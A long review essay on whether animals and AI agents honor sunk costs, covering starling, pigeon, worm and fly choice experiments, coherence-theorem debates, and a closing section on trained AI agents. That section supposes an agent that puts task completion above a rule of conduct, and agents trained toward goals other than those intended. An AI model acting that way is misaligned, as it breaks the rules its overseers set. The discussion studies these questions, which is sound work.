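| 10 seconds or 10 seconds | Worse or better | Preferred the one that had been better |
| 5 seconds or 10 seconds | Better or better | Preferred 5 seconds |
| 10 seconds or 14 seconds | Worse or better | No preference |

The gull from the earlier example shows why a sensible forager might store such values. A crab was worth 5 to it on a poor beach but only 1 on a rich one, where its time was worth more. Suppose brown crabs live on the poor beach and equally nutritious green crabs live on the rich one. Each value is right for its own beach, but a gull that remembers 5 for brown crabs and 1 for green ones will wrongly choose a brown crab over a slightly bigger green one when it finds both on the same beach.

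The starlings remembered both the delay and the value of each key. During a trial, they pecked fastest around the time the food was due, and on both 10-second keys the peak came at 10 seconds. If they had thought their preferred key was quicker, their pecking on it would have peaked earlier. They apparently preferred that key even though they knew the two waits were equal.

Kacelnik and colleagues explain how this could happen with a model in which the bird never compares its options. When a starling meets a single key, it pecks after a short delay, which varies from trial to trial but tends to be shorter for keys it values more. When it meets two keys at once, both delays start together and the bird pecks the key whose delay ends first. Suppose the delay for one key is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 3 seconds, and the delay for the other anywhere between 2 and 4. The bird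 can choose the second key only if both delays fall between 2 and 3 seconds, which happens a quarter of the time, and it then chooses that key half the time. It therefore chooses the first key 7 times out of 8.

The model predicts that birds should peck sooner when they have a choice, because slower responses tend to lose the race. If they were weighing up the options, they should take longer. Animals were quicker when choosing in four experiments, and there was no reliable difference in two. *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2013), which repeated the experiment with the two settings, was one of those two. However, how quickly the starlings had pecked each key when it appeared alone still predicted their choices.

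Cuttlefish can also learn to undervalue the better of two options. In *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, Kuo and Chiao (2020) found that cuttlefish normally chose two shrimps over one. After six trials in which choosing one shrimp over none earned them a small reward, they chose one shrimp over two significantly more often. Satiation could not explain the change, because cuttlefish that had eaten six small shrimps without making any choices still preferred two.

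### Relief after hard work

Thomas Zentall has a rival explanation for why animals prefer food that took more work to get. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (Zentall, 2023) reviews experiments in which pigeons pecked 20 times on some trials to get a signal for food, and only once on others to get a different signal for the same food. When they later chose between the two signals, they preferred the one that had followed 20 pecks.

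People do something similar, which psychologists have explained as a way of justifying effort. Someone who endures an unpleasant initiation to join a club may decide that the club must be worth it. Zentall, in *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort*, doubts that pigeons need to justify themselves, and attributes their preference to within-trial contrast. On this account, twenty pecks are unpleasant, so a signal that ends them brings relief and seems better than a signal that follows a single peck. Children and adults who did much the same task as the pigeons showed the same preference. When asked to explain their choices, the adults rarely mentioned the effort.

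In both explanations, the value of food depends on how much the animal's situation improves when the food arrives. In state-dependent valuation, the animal's energy reserves or general condition improve, whereas in within-trial contrast, the animal feels better, whatever made it feel bad.

The small amount of energy involved favors the contrast explanation. Suppose 20 pecks, which take a pigeon about ten seconds, use a thousandth of its reserves. Under the square-root formula, a small meal would be worth only about 0.05% more after the pecks than before them, and a pigeon seems unlikely to detect so small a difference.

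Another of Zentall's results fits both explanations. On some trials, pigeons pecked, got food, and then saw a signal for more food. On other trials, they pecked, got no food, and then saw a different signal for food. They preferred the second signal. This could be relief after disappointment, but it could also be because a pigeon that has just eaten is slightly less hungry, so the next meal improves its condition less.

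Delays separate the explanations better, because waiting is unpleasant but uses little energy. Zentall reports that pigeons preferred a signal that followed a delay to one that followed no delay. Kacelnik and colleagues describe three experiments in which Aw, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2011) taught starlings about food that came after different delays or numbers of flights, then offered it without the delays or flights. In the two experiments with delays, the starlings had no preference. In the third, they preferred the food that had taken more flying, and their preferences among the three options formed a consistent ranking.

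Some experiments on within-trial contrast have also failed to replicate the preference. Aw and colleagues think their results may help explain this. If the effect is dependable only when the task affects an animal's energy, experiments that used light work or waiting might well disagree. Pigeons may also differ from starlings, or both explanations may be partly right. The starling results are the better evidence for state-dependent valuation, because the researchers varied hunger directly and found the same preference in several species.

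Whether the animals are coherent depends little on which explanation is right. Zentall's pigeons also chose between signals for identical food, so they lost nothing by their preference. If relief can make an animal accept worse food, the animal should lose in the same way as one that accepts worse food because of a memory of hunger.

### An inferior third option

Hunger can also make an animal's choices look inconsistent, even when memory plays no part. This matters for the claim, mentioned earlier with the gull, that honeybees, gray jays and hummingbirds violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In people, the usual explanation is that a third option changes how they see the first two. Bateson (2002) found some support for this idea in starlings. Their rankings were consistent, but they preferred their favorite to their second choice more strongly when a third option was present.

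Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik suspected that hunger might be a simpler explanation for such shifts. Animals have to learn about a third option by taking it many times, and if it is poor, they will be hungrier by the time of the test. The researchers tested this with four options in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*.

| Option | Food | Delay | Units per minute, with the pause |
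|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 units | 10 seconds | 4.3 |
| Small | 2 units | 4 seconds | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 units | 20 seconds | 3.8 |
| Meager decoy | 1 unit | 4 seconds | 0.9 |

The researchers wanted to know how the birds chose between a large and a small option that gave the same amount of food per second of delay. They used two decoys, options that no bird should prefer because each was worse than one of the main options. The slow decoy gave as much food as the large option but later, and the meager decoy gave less food than the small option after the same delay. The decoys gave equally little food per second of delay, but the slow decoy gave much more food over a whole session because of the long pauses between trials.

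In the first main experiment, the researchers left out the decoys and gave ten starlings extra food to match what each decoy would have provided. The birds generally preferred the large option, and more strongly when they got the smaller supplement. Hunger alone could therefore change how strongly they preferred one option over the other.

Twelve other starlings then learned about the two main options and a decoy, and made choices with and without the decoy present. Each bird did this once with the slow decoy and once with the meager one. The researchers let the decoys affect how much food six of the birds got. These birds tended to prefer the large option more strongly in sessions with the meager decoy. The other six got extra food twice in every block of nine trials, so their total was the same with either decoy, and their preference did not change detectably.

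The starlings favored the large option when the meager decoy left them short of food. Theories of how decoys work in people predict the opposite shift. According to these theories, the meager decoy should make the small option look better, and the slow decoy should make the large option look better because it offers the same food as the large option, but later.

Removing the decoy at the moment of choice also made no significant difference in either group, as long as the bird had been getting the same decoy in that part of the experiment. If the birds had been comparing the main options with the decoy in front of them, its absence should have mattered.

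The formula explains why a hungry bird might favor the large option more strongly than a better-fed one. With 4 units of reserves, a bird that chooses 2 units of food instead of 5 loses √9 − √6 = 0.55. With 20 units, it loses √25 − √22 = 0.31. If animals sample poorer options less when the loss is larger, the hungrier bird will choose the large option more often. The birds were also slower to start pecking in the better-fed sessions, so they may simply have been less attentive.

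The evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming. Each group had only six birds, and in the simplest comparison the shift in the group without extra food was not quite significant (p = 0.06). One of the two predicted violations of regularity was barely significant (p = 0.049), as was a change in the birds' relative preference (p = 0.039). Finding no shift in six well-fed birds is weak evidence that there was none. The case rests mainly on the consistency of the results, since hunger produced the shift without a decoy, and the decoys had no detectable effect once hunger was equal.

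Schuck-Paim and colleagues also reconsider the gray jays. One group of jays first made 25 choices between one raisin and three, while another group chose between two tubes with one raisin each. Both groups then chose between one raisin a short way into a tube and three raisins further in, where a bird is presumably in more danger. The second group preferred the three raisins more strongly. But by then the first group had collected about 62 raisins and the second only 25, so the second group had more to gain from taking the risk.

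Hunger may also explain why the hummingbirds more strongly preferred the richer of two flowers when a poorer third flower was available. If they visited the third flower about a fifth of the time, they took in less energy than before and had more reason to favor the richer one. Neither reinterpretation is a test, and the researchers call for a check on how long the hummingbirds paused between bouts of feeding. The researchers do not claim that hunger accounts for every inconsistency, and they warn that its effect is hard to predict because other studies found that hungrier animals favored smaller, quicker rewards.

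### Present need and remembered need

The starlings with the decoys and the starlings that waited longer for food both made choices that depended on past hunger, but only the birds with the decoys had a present reason to do so. When the meager decoy had left them short of food, a large meal was worth more to them than it would have been after better sessions. They were like the third fox, which kept digging because it was hungrier.

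The birds that accepted a 15-second delay instead of a 10-second one were in the same condition whichever key they chose. They preferred the key that had once brought greater relief from hunger, even though that hunger had passed. A well-fed fox would be behaving the same way if it dug through a frozen layer to reach rabbit meat and ignored a pheasant on the surface because it was starving the last time it ate rabbit.

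If an animal's present need explains its choice, feeding it just before the test should change its preference. In the experiments on remembered value, feeding did not. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* cites the same result for grasshoppers, and reports that monkeys' preferences among rewards also appeared stable whether or not they were hungry. But other work has found that most neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain that seems to represent value, become less active once monkeys are full. Present need evidently affects the brain even when it doesn't change the order of the animal's preferences.

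The decoy experiment doesn't completely separate the two kinds of need, because the decoy also affected the birds' condition while they were learning about the options. A hungry bird would have remembered a bigger difference between the large and small meals, and might have chosen by that memory. One result does favor present need. In birds without extra food, the preference for the large option grew faster during a session when the decoy was meager, as we would expect if they were responding to a growing difference in how much they had eaten. Either way, the birds' condition when they chose differed between treatments, so the shift in preference doesn't count against coherence.

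Because starlings remember the delays, their choice of the slower key is harder to attribute to missing information than the wasps' fights over burrows. A *Sphex* wasp may be unable to tell how many katydids her rival has added, but a starling knows that one wait is 10 seconds and the other 15, and could in principle work out what each meal is worth to it now.

How much an animal would gain by correcting such memories depends on how often they mislead it. Suppose a starling eats grubs in winter, when it has 1 unit of reserves, and cherries in summer, when it has 25, and that each meal adds 24 units. It remembers grubs as worth 4 and cherries as worth 2. When it finds a grub in winter or a cherry in summer, the remembered value is correct, and the bird can use it to decide how hard to try for the food. The memory misleads it only when it finds both at once. Kacelnik and colleagues, like Tanya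 Latty, think this is rare in the wild. They expect the rule to serve animals well there because food eaten when an animal is hungry or food is scarce usually does bring greater benefits. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, make a similar case for another starling preference, which would benefit the birds in the wild but leads to poor choices in the laboratory.

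## When adding internal state explains a choice and when it could explain any choice

The starlings that waited 15 seconds for food they could have had in 10 were wasteful only if their memory of past hunger isn't part of their internal state. If it is, choosing the slower key may have been best for a bird in that state. Hunger, fatigue and knowledge have explained other apparent mistakes in the same way, often correctly. But if we can add anything we like to an animal's internal state, we can explain any choice as the best one, so the explanation is no evidence that the animal chose well.

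### Why some description always fits

Suppose an animal's history, meaning everything it has sensed and done so far, determines its action. If we define the animal's present state as that whole history, its action depends only on its present state, however much the past affects it. When the two foxes reached the frozen layer, one stopped and the other kept digging because of the work it had done. Under this definition, both foxes respond only to the present.

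It is just as easy to construct a utility function that π maximizes. One such function assigns 1 to a complete history if every action in it is the one π would have taken, and 0 otherwise. An animal that follows π gets 1 whatever happens in its environment, and no other policy can get more, so the animal maximizes expected utility. The function has to score the history as a whole. If it gave a point for each action that matched π, an animal might score higher by departing from π once to escape a hawk, then living longer and collecting more points.

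Rohin Shah argues that coherence does not imply goal-directed behavior, because any behavior maximizes some utility function over whole histories. Few people would say that a robot that only twitches has goals, yet some such function ranks its twitching highest. AI Impacts grants that the robot might care about whole histories. Money-pump arguments lose their force for the same reason. Omohundro's taxi rider, whose circular preferences keep them traveling between the same cities, may prefer a life with more taxi rides.

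Kacelnik's definition of economic rationality leaves open what an animal's choices are for, so a bird that consistently preferred red beads to berries could satisfy it and starve. Gigerenzer reads work by Kacelnik and his colleagues as showing that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behavior. The economist Amartya Sen has also criticized the idea that internal consistency makes choices rational. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that for Sen, rationality means subjecting one's choices to reasoned scrutiny. A biologist can't expect a bird to do this, but can check whether its choices bring it food, safety or young.

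### Naming the resources first

John Wentworth answers Shah's argument by pointing out that coherence theorems assume there are resources, such as money, energy or time, and that the agent wants more of them, if only to exchange for something else. The agent prefers X to Y if it will give up resources to move from Y to X. If it could have reached the same outcome with fewer resources no matter how uncertain events turned out, it has wasted some, and no utility function that values those resources fits its behavior.

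Coherence then has testable consequences. Wentworth suggests applying it to *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims in search of food. A biologist who assumes the bacterium economizes on energy can predict something about how it swims. If the prediction fails, the biologist has learned something about the bacterium or the pressures that shaped it.

Shah accepts most of this. He agrees that a particular system's limited resources are often obvious, and that coherence theorems then have nontrivial implications. He objects to the abstract argument that infers an agent's behavior from its intelligence without mentioning the assumption about resources. The two positions are compatible, and for animals both imply that researchers should decide what counts as a resource before looking at the choices. One critic calls a utility function built to fit choices already observed a "Texas sharpshooter utility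 function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

A classroom example from the same debate shows why the choice of resource isn't arbitrary when agents are under selection. Schoolchildren trade shares in a pretend stock market and care only about making the prices show their favorite numbers. They may be perfectly coherent by their own standards, but they leave easy profits for anyone who wants money. The reply was that the children would soon run out of money, and players who wanted it would then set the prices. Natural selection likewise works against animals that waste food and time, whatever those animals care about.

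### Testing a proposed state

Even after we name the resources, someone can explain any choice by inventing an internal state, such as a mood, to suit it. Wentworth gives an example in which the unseen state is real. A bookmaker changes his odds when he receives private tips. Outsiders see no reason for the changes, yet he wastes nothing. An onlooker who says "he must have heard something" happens to be right, but could say the same about a bookmaker who changed his odds at random.

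Four kinds of evidence would separate the two bookmakers.

- **Measurement:** someone can detect the state without looking at the choice it is supposed to explain. Phone records show a call shortly before the odds changed.
- **Experiment:** changing the state changes the choice. A friend calls with a made-up tip, and the odds move.
- **Prediction:** a state inferred from some choices predicts others. If the bookmaker trusts one caller enough to halve the odds on a horse, he should react strongly to the same caller at the next race.
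- **Future success:** the state makes a difference to what the chooser can still gain or lose, measured in resources named beforehand. The bookmaker loses less money when he follows the tips than when he ignores them.

The whole-history state from the formal construction cannot predict choices. Even if a researcher recorded everything a fox had ever done, the fox would never have the same history twice, and in that construction its choice after one history implies nothing about its choice after another. A state variable can predict choices only if it treats many different histories as the same.

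The table applies the tests to four states that could explain why an animal persists or prefers costly food.

| Proposed state | Measurement | Experiment | Prediction | Future success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Yes, from reserves or recent meals | Yes, by feeding | In part, since its effect differs between studies | Yes |
| Willingness to wait | Not yet | Not directly | In part, since the simple model misfits how often animals finish | Only if it reflects something like hunger |
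| Remembered value | Yes, from how soon a bird pecks a key shown alone | Yes, by making the bird hungry while it learns | Yes, for starlings' choices between keys | Often in the wild, but not in the laboratory tests |
| Tally of past spending | Yes, by counting | Yes, by setting the work required | Disputed | No |

Hunger is the strongest of the internal-state explanations, but it has pushed animals toward larger meals in some studies and quicker ones in others. A researcher who cites it after the fact can therefore explain a shift in either direction. The explanation is informative only if the researcher predicts the direction beforehand.

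Researchers have so far inferred willingness to wait, the hidden quantity in Ott and colleagues' model, only from the quitting it is meant to explain. Ott and colleagues propose offering the animal a small reward to leave, which would measure willingness separately. Even with that measurement, a willingness that drifts at random would explain why the animal quits without giving it a reason to quit. Willingness would bear on the animal's future success only if it varied with something that changes what the food is worth.

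Remembered value can predict new choices without being refitted. If the starlings that were indifferent between delays of 17.5 and 10 seconds divide value by delay, they should also be indifferent between 35 and 20 seconds. If their indifference point were elsewhere, the theory would need another adjustment, and each adjustment would bring it closer to fitting any result.

But remembered value doesn't make the birds' choice a good one, because their future gains didn't depend on which key they had learned about when hungry. Remembered value matters for future success only where past relief indicates what the food is worth now, which may be common in the wild.

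A tally of time and effort already spent is the easiest of the four to measure and to change. Experimenters can count a pigeon's pecks and require as many as they like. If the closed-door experiment showed that rats held longer in the wait zone become more willing to stay, then time spent would be a cause of their behavior, and any accurate model of a rat would have to include it. The rat would still not be forward-looking, because the time behind the door doesn't change how soon the pellet comes or, hunger aside, how much good it does.

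Any judgment about future success is provisional, because a researcher can overlook a benefit. The macaques' extra seconds of washing seemed useless until someone considered the effect on their teeth. Anyone who defends a tally by appealing to an overlooked benefit should name the benefit and say how to look for it.

### A circle in worms and a ranking in flies

The nematode study mentioned earlier, *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, is a good case for the tests because the researchers found the state behind an inconsistent choice. They put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with one chemical at two opposite edges and another at the other two, and counted where the worms went. They tested all 378 pairs of 28 options, which were various doses of seven chemicals and a plain buffer.

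In more than 85% of the pairs, the worms preferred the option that had attracted them more when tested against the buffer, so one ranking accounts for most of their choices. Of the 243 triples of three different chemicals that the researchers could classify with confidence, only 3% formed a cycle. In the clearest case, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

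A group's choices can form a cycle even if no member's choices do. Suppose one worm ranks three odors A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To check for this, the researchers retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. These worms preferred diacetyl on the retest, so lasting differences between worms can't explain the cycle.

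The cause was interference between odors. When the researchers spread a little diacetyl through the dish, the worms became less attracted to trimethylthiazole, and with a moderate amount they moved away from it. Trimethylthiazole in the background did not affect their attraction to diacetyl. The interference has to be unequal, because equal interference in both directions would cancel out. Suppose that isoamyl alcohol has a pull of 10 on its own, trimethylthiazole 8 and diacetyl 6. If trimethylthiazole reduces the pull of isoamyl alcohol by 3, trimethylthiazole wins 8 to 7. If diacetyl reduces the pull of trimethylthiazole by 3, diacetyl wins 6 to 5. Isoamyl alcohol still beats diacetyl 10 to 6, so the preferences form a cycle.

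The researchers also recorded the activity of the worms' chemical-sensing neurons. A pair called AWA, which drives a worm forward, responded less to either odor when the other was in the background. Another pair, AWC, which makes a worm turn, became more active in response to trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was in the background, but not the other way round.

The smell of diacetyl is therefore a state that researchers can measure, change, and use to predict where worms will go. If we treat "trimethylthiazole with diacetyl nearby" as a different option from trimethylthiazole alone, the circle disappears, as it did when we counted the gull's worm bed as more than a meal. But the gull gathered more food by choosing in a circle, while the researchers traced the worms' circle to its cause without finding that a worm gains anything by it. The response may be useful around some mixture of odors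 in rotting fruit, but that is untested.

Fruit flies chose consistently without any added state. Arbuthnott and colleagues, whose males ranked ten inbred lines of females, tested all 45 pairs of lines and gave each male a single choice. On a scale where 1 means that no three lines formed a circle, the males scored 0.95, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same score. Males of an unrelated strain scored 0.99. Males in the dark and blind mutants both scored 1, and mutants that couldn't detect certain chemicals on the females scored 0.97. Losing one sense didn't disturb the ranking, whereas the worms' choices depended on how odors interacted within a single sense. (Chemically impaired males in the dark mated too rarely to test.)

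This is strong evidence that the choices were consistent, but each male chose only once, so the ranking describes the population. Two unrelated strains agreed closely, which suggests but doesn't prove that individual males share it. The females also influenced the choices. Some lines of females accepted courtship sooner, and those lines tended to do better in the choice tests, with a correlation of 0.81. Males given pairs of headless females, which can't respond, spent more time near the usually preferred line in four of five comparisons, though not every difference was statistically significant. A consistent ranking can therefore come partly from how two animals respond to each other.

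A fixed ranking fits these males' choices well, but it is much less clear that the ranking benefits them by leading to more offspring. Males tended to mate with the more productive line only when the researchers excluded one line, whose females had many young but attracted few males. After the researchers corrected for the females' willingness to mate, the males' choices were still fairly consistent (0.88) but were no longer related to the number of offspring.

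The flies and the worms also had not invested anything before they chose. Their choices are evidence about whether selection produces consistent preferences among options, but a species could have consistent preferences and still weigh every past effort when it chooses.

### Reasons to care about one's own past

People can tell researchers what they care about, and some philosophers think it can be reasonable to care about one's past efforts. Steele (1996) derives the standard advice to ignore sunk costs from the idea that an action costs whatever one gives up by taking it. A person can accept this and still want a future outcome because of what happened in the past.

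Nozick's theater-goer, who buys a ticket early to make himself go, is the weakest example. Steele objected, and Doody also notes in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), that the benefit comes from being someone who honors sunk costs. That benefit gives the man no reason, on the night, to think the play is worth seeing.

Thomas Kelly's *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) proposes that a person's preferences about outcomes may include a preference that other people's sacrifices not be in vain, an example quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004). Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) gives the general idea that an action's value depends partly on what happens afterward, so a present action can redeem an earlier one. Kelly is more concerned to show that actions people describe as honoring sunk costs may be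 rational than to defend honoring sunk costs. *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) accepts that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but denies that a past investment is sunk while its significance can still change. Its significance is roughly what it contributes to someone's excellence as an agent who pursues goals over time.

Suppose a volunteer can finish one of two half-built footbridges. Both need the same work and will serve the same number of walkers, but the villagers who built the first half of one bridge died in a landslide. She finishes that bridge. If she values an ordinary finished bridge at 10 and a bridge that completes the villagers' work at 12, she is coherent, like the climber who wanted to finish what she had begun, and her utility function is defined over histories.

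Doody's own explanation is that people honor sunk costs to protect their reputation. Someone who bought a $100 opera ticket and no longer wants to go would have done better, by her own standards, not to buy it. Staying home reveals this to everyone, including herself, while going lets her pretend that she still wanted to see the opera. The desire to hide such misfortunes explains why only some lost money affects later choices. A man who gets an opera ticket in his change by mistake also loses $100, but he feels no pressure to go, since getting the ticket doesn't reflect on his judgment. People don't burn down their houses to get some use out of their fire insurance. A camper who rents an expensive raincoat doesn't wear it in sunshine either, because that would only draw attention to the mistake.

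Doody recognizes that his explanation risks being trivial, because a suitable desire could, in a sense, justify any behavior, even poking oneself in the eye. He answers that people who appeared reliable found better partners, so a desire to tell flattering stories about oneself spread, and people came to want this for its own sake. He compares it to the taste for sweetness, which evolved because sugar has calories but also makes people enjoy calorie-free sweetener. This explanation is speculative, but it gives the desire a use that doesn't depend on the choices it explains. It also fits experiments in which people honored sunk costs less when everyone could see that further spending would do worse than never having started, though Doody calls the evidence far from conclusive.

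He also asks what "the same future" includes. By his definition, someone honors sunk costs if she continues but would not have continued, all else equal, had she spent nothing. If unused tickets make her feel guilty, it isn't obvious whether "all else" includes the guilt. In his extreme example, opera tickets explode if nobody uses them. Anyone with a ticket would go to stay alive, whatever the ticket had cost. Going to avoid guilt is somewhere between going because of the price and going to avoid the explosion. Under the test of future success, an animal's bad feeling would matter only if it changed the animal's food, safety or young.

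A trajectory utility function can give the fox such a feeling. Suppose the fox that kept digging values food and effort as before, but loses another 4 units if it abandons a hole after 4 units of work. At the frozen layer, stopping now leaves it at −4 − 4 = −8 and digging on leaves it at 10 − 16 = −6, so it digs. It would have planned this from the start, and it would no longer give up anything to commit to stopping. Its choices are now consistent, but its food minus effort is still 1 unit lower per cache, on average, than that of the fox that stops.

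This rescue gives up the prediction that there will be no sunk-cost effect, which follows from a state-based utility function. With a trajectory utility function, past spending may make continuing more likely, less likely, or neither. People sometimes show the opposite of the usual effect. Suppose someone buys an old house for $200,000, and then the market falls. She can sell it as it is for $150,000, or spend $40,000 on repairs and sell it for $200,000, which leaves her with $10,000 more than selling it now. Experiments that Doody cites suggest that people are reluctant to finish such projects once the total cost exceeds the value, although they would do the repairs if the house had been a gift. A desire to redeem past spending would make her finish, and a desire to keep within a budget would make her sell. Both are coherent over histories, so coherence doesn't predict which she will do.

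Doody's account could not explain just any choice, because it specifies when the pull of sunk costs should appear. Telling a flattering story about oneself takes abilities that he thinks other animals and young children probably lack, so he expects neither to honor sunk costs, and he cites Arkes and Ayton's review as support. If mice and rats turned out to value a pellet more because they had waited for it, reputation could not be the reason. A simpler mechanism would have to explain their behavior, and it might also explain some of the sunk-cost behavior in people.

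## Whether the evidence from evolution carries over to trained AI systems

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of mostly human-written text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as fixing a bug in a program, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that earned a high reward. Both stages keep whatever scores well, as natural selection does, which is a reason to expect them to remove waste and produce coherent agents too. But training differs from selection in ways that affect whether an agent would come to count sunk costs.

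### What each process scores

Selection depends on how many descendants an animal leaves over its whole life, so it penalizes almost any waste of food, time or energy. Reinforcement learning scores each episode, or single attempt at a task, using a reward that developers define, so it penalizes only the waste that lowers this reward.

Suppose a coding agent has 100 steps to fix a bug, and its reward is 1 if the program then works and 0 if it doesn't. After 60 steps, its first approach has a 20% chance of working in the remaining steps, while a fresh approach would have a 50% chance. If the agent stays with the first approach because of the work it has already done, its expected reward is 0.2 instead of 0.5, so training will discourage the habit.

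Now suppose there is no other approach, and the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. The agent gets no reward for giving up, and taking the last 40 steps doesn't reduce its reward, so training will teach it to keep going. This persistence will be wasteful if its owner later has to pay for every step. Like the squirrel that always finishes its nuts, the agent would be inefficient, but not because of its past effort.

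### How each process makes changes

Natural selection depends on random mutations, and an animal passes on its good and bad traits together. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's score, then changes them all slightly to improve that score. This can remove a small inefficiency that would survive in an animal population. But reinforcement learning has to estimate these effects from a limited number of attempts, so luck can hide small differences, as it can in evolution.

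Training can change what a system knows as readily as what it values. Samuelson and Swinkels argued that selection gives animals tastes partly because it can't easily build in knowledge, such as what vitamin A does. A language model can learn this from text. An urge to finish might help an animal that can't judge how close it is to success, but a system that can learn to judge this needs that urge less.

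Neither evolution nor AI training simply maximizes a fixed quantity. The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) points out that sexual selection can produce traits such as the peacock's tail, which help some males outcompete others while lowering the fitness of the species. Reinforcement learning often uses data that earlier versions of the model generated, and it may train several interacting models at once, so what it optimizes changes during training. Sohl-Dickstein concludes that coherence doesn't follow automatically from training on a well-defined objective.

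### Learning within a lifetime

Macaskill and Hackenberg's pigeons had evolved the ability to learn, and they learned within a few sessions to quit bad trials. Critics of the analogy between evolution and AI training argue that it confuses evolution with learning within a lifetime. Steven Byrnes argued in 2021 that the genome corresponds to the learning algorithm that people write, and that an animal's lifetime of learning corresponds to training. Quintin Pope made a related argument in 2023, that evolution shaped the brain's learning process and reward circuits but had no direct control over the values a person ends up with, whereas training adjusts the network itself.

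The dispute is mainly about goals. Yudkowsky and others cite humans as an example of optimization producing agents that want something other than what they were optimized for. Natural selection favored leaving more descendants, yet people use contraception. Byrnes and Pope's objections weaken the inference that AI training will fail in the same way. But the example still shows that optimizing for an outcome doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it, and the critics can accept this.

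If the critics are right that training corresponds to learning within a lifetime rather than to evolution, we can learn more about AI from laboratory experiments on pigeons than from the evolutionary history of wasps. The pigeons' persistence depended on the tasks they had met before, and a trained agent's may depend as heavily on the tasks it was trained on. But selection also shaped the pigeons' brains, so even this comparison involves both processes.

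### When conditions change

A trained system can also face conditions it never met in training. The coding agent that learned to use all its steps might later work on a project where every step costs money. Its rule would then no longer suit its conditions, like the rule of a bee that expects one long flight to follow another where this isn't true.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models such a change for AI agents. It builds on an evolutionary model that Brennan and Lo published in 2011. (The mice that nested in the valley or on the hill illustrated a later version of that model.) In the new model, an agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. All copies of the agent face the same circumstances, and only those that choose the rewarded action produce further copies.

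Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and good conduct 20% of the time. As with the mice, the line grows fastest in the long run if its copies choose each option as often as it is rewarded, although each copy then succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. By the same formula, a line that chose the task 95% of the time would grow about 13% more slowly per generation than one that chose it 80% of the time.

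This result doesn't apply directly to ordinary reinforcement learning, which usually aims to maximize average reward. Always choosing the task earns 0.8 on average and matching the environment earns 0.68, so training would push the agent to always choose the task. The evolutionary model fits better when copies of an AI system succeed or fail together, as when a company withdraws a system after one serious violation. Brennan and colleagues note that the exact result depends on shared circumstances and all-or-nothing reproduction.

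They also consider an agent that learns by counting how often the environment has rewarded each action. Suppose it has seen 80 rewards for the task and 20 for conduct, and chooses the task 80% of the time. If training then rewards only the task, that figure rises to 90% after 100 more rewards. If the agent had started with 800 and 200, the same shift would take 1,000 more. But an agent that remembers only its last 100 rewards would lose everything it had learned about conduct after 100 rewards for the task.

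Copies of an agent with different pasts may act differently in the same situation, as the honeybees that had known better nectar did. In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent carries over only information about which actions are rewarded, so the model gives no reason to expect the agent to count the effort it has spent. Their experiments with small neural networks suggest that memory matters there too, though they don't claim that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

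### Which animal mechanisms have counterparts

| Source of the behavior in animals | Counterpart in a trained agent |
|---|---|
| Limited memory | Yes, if the agent loses access to earlier parts of a long task |
| Rules tuned to past conditions | Yes, if its work differs from its training |
| Less left for the future after heavy investment | Yes, if it has a limited budget of steps or money |
| Values learned under need | Only if the agent has something like reserves and learns values that depend on them |
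| Present hunger or fatigue | None in an ordinary language model |

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Suppose an agent has spent two days writing a program and can no longer see its notes on why it chose the design. The thirty files it has written are evidence that it once thought the design was good, as in Baliga and Ely's memory model. Keeping a record of the reasons would remove this source of apparent sunk-cost behavior.

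State-dependent valuation has a weaker counterpart in trained AI systems. A video game character gains more from a medicine pack when it is badly hurt, so an agent that learned about one kind of pack while its character was hurt might overvalue that kind later. An ordinary language model has no energy reserves that could produce this kind of error.

Language models, unlike animals, could also learn sunk-cost behavior from human writing. Their training text includes the cultural rule against waste that Zentall suggested as a cause of the human fallacy, along with stories of people who followed it. A model could imitate the behavior without ever having gained or lost anything by it. The training text also includes economics textbooks that explain why the behavior is a mistake.

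### Experiments on failing investments

Escalation of commitment is people's tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested for it in o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, using an adapted version of a classic business exercise. The participant plays a financial executive at a company that has given one of its two divisions $10 million for research. Five years later, the executive must divide another $20 million between them. The model had chosen the first division itself in half the trials, and a predecessor had chosen it in the other half. Each figure below is an average over 500 trials.

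| Who chose the division | New money after it did badly | New money after it did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

People in the original study gave the most when they were responsible for a choice that had turned out badly. The model instead gave failing divisions about a quarter of the money, and slightly less when the choice had been its own. This is evidence that the model doesn't share this human pattern, but the experiment doesn't test for a strict sunk-cost effect, because the earlier investment was always $10 million. Only the responsible executive was told that its job depended on good judgment, so the future consequences of the decision also differed slightly between conditions.

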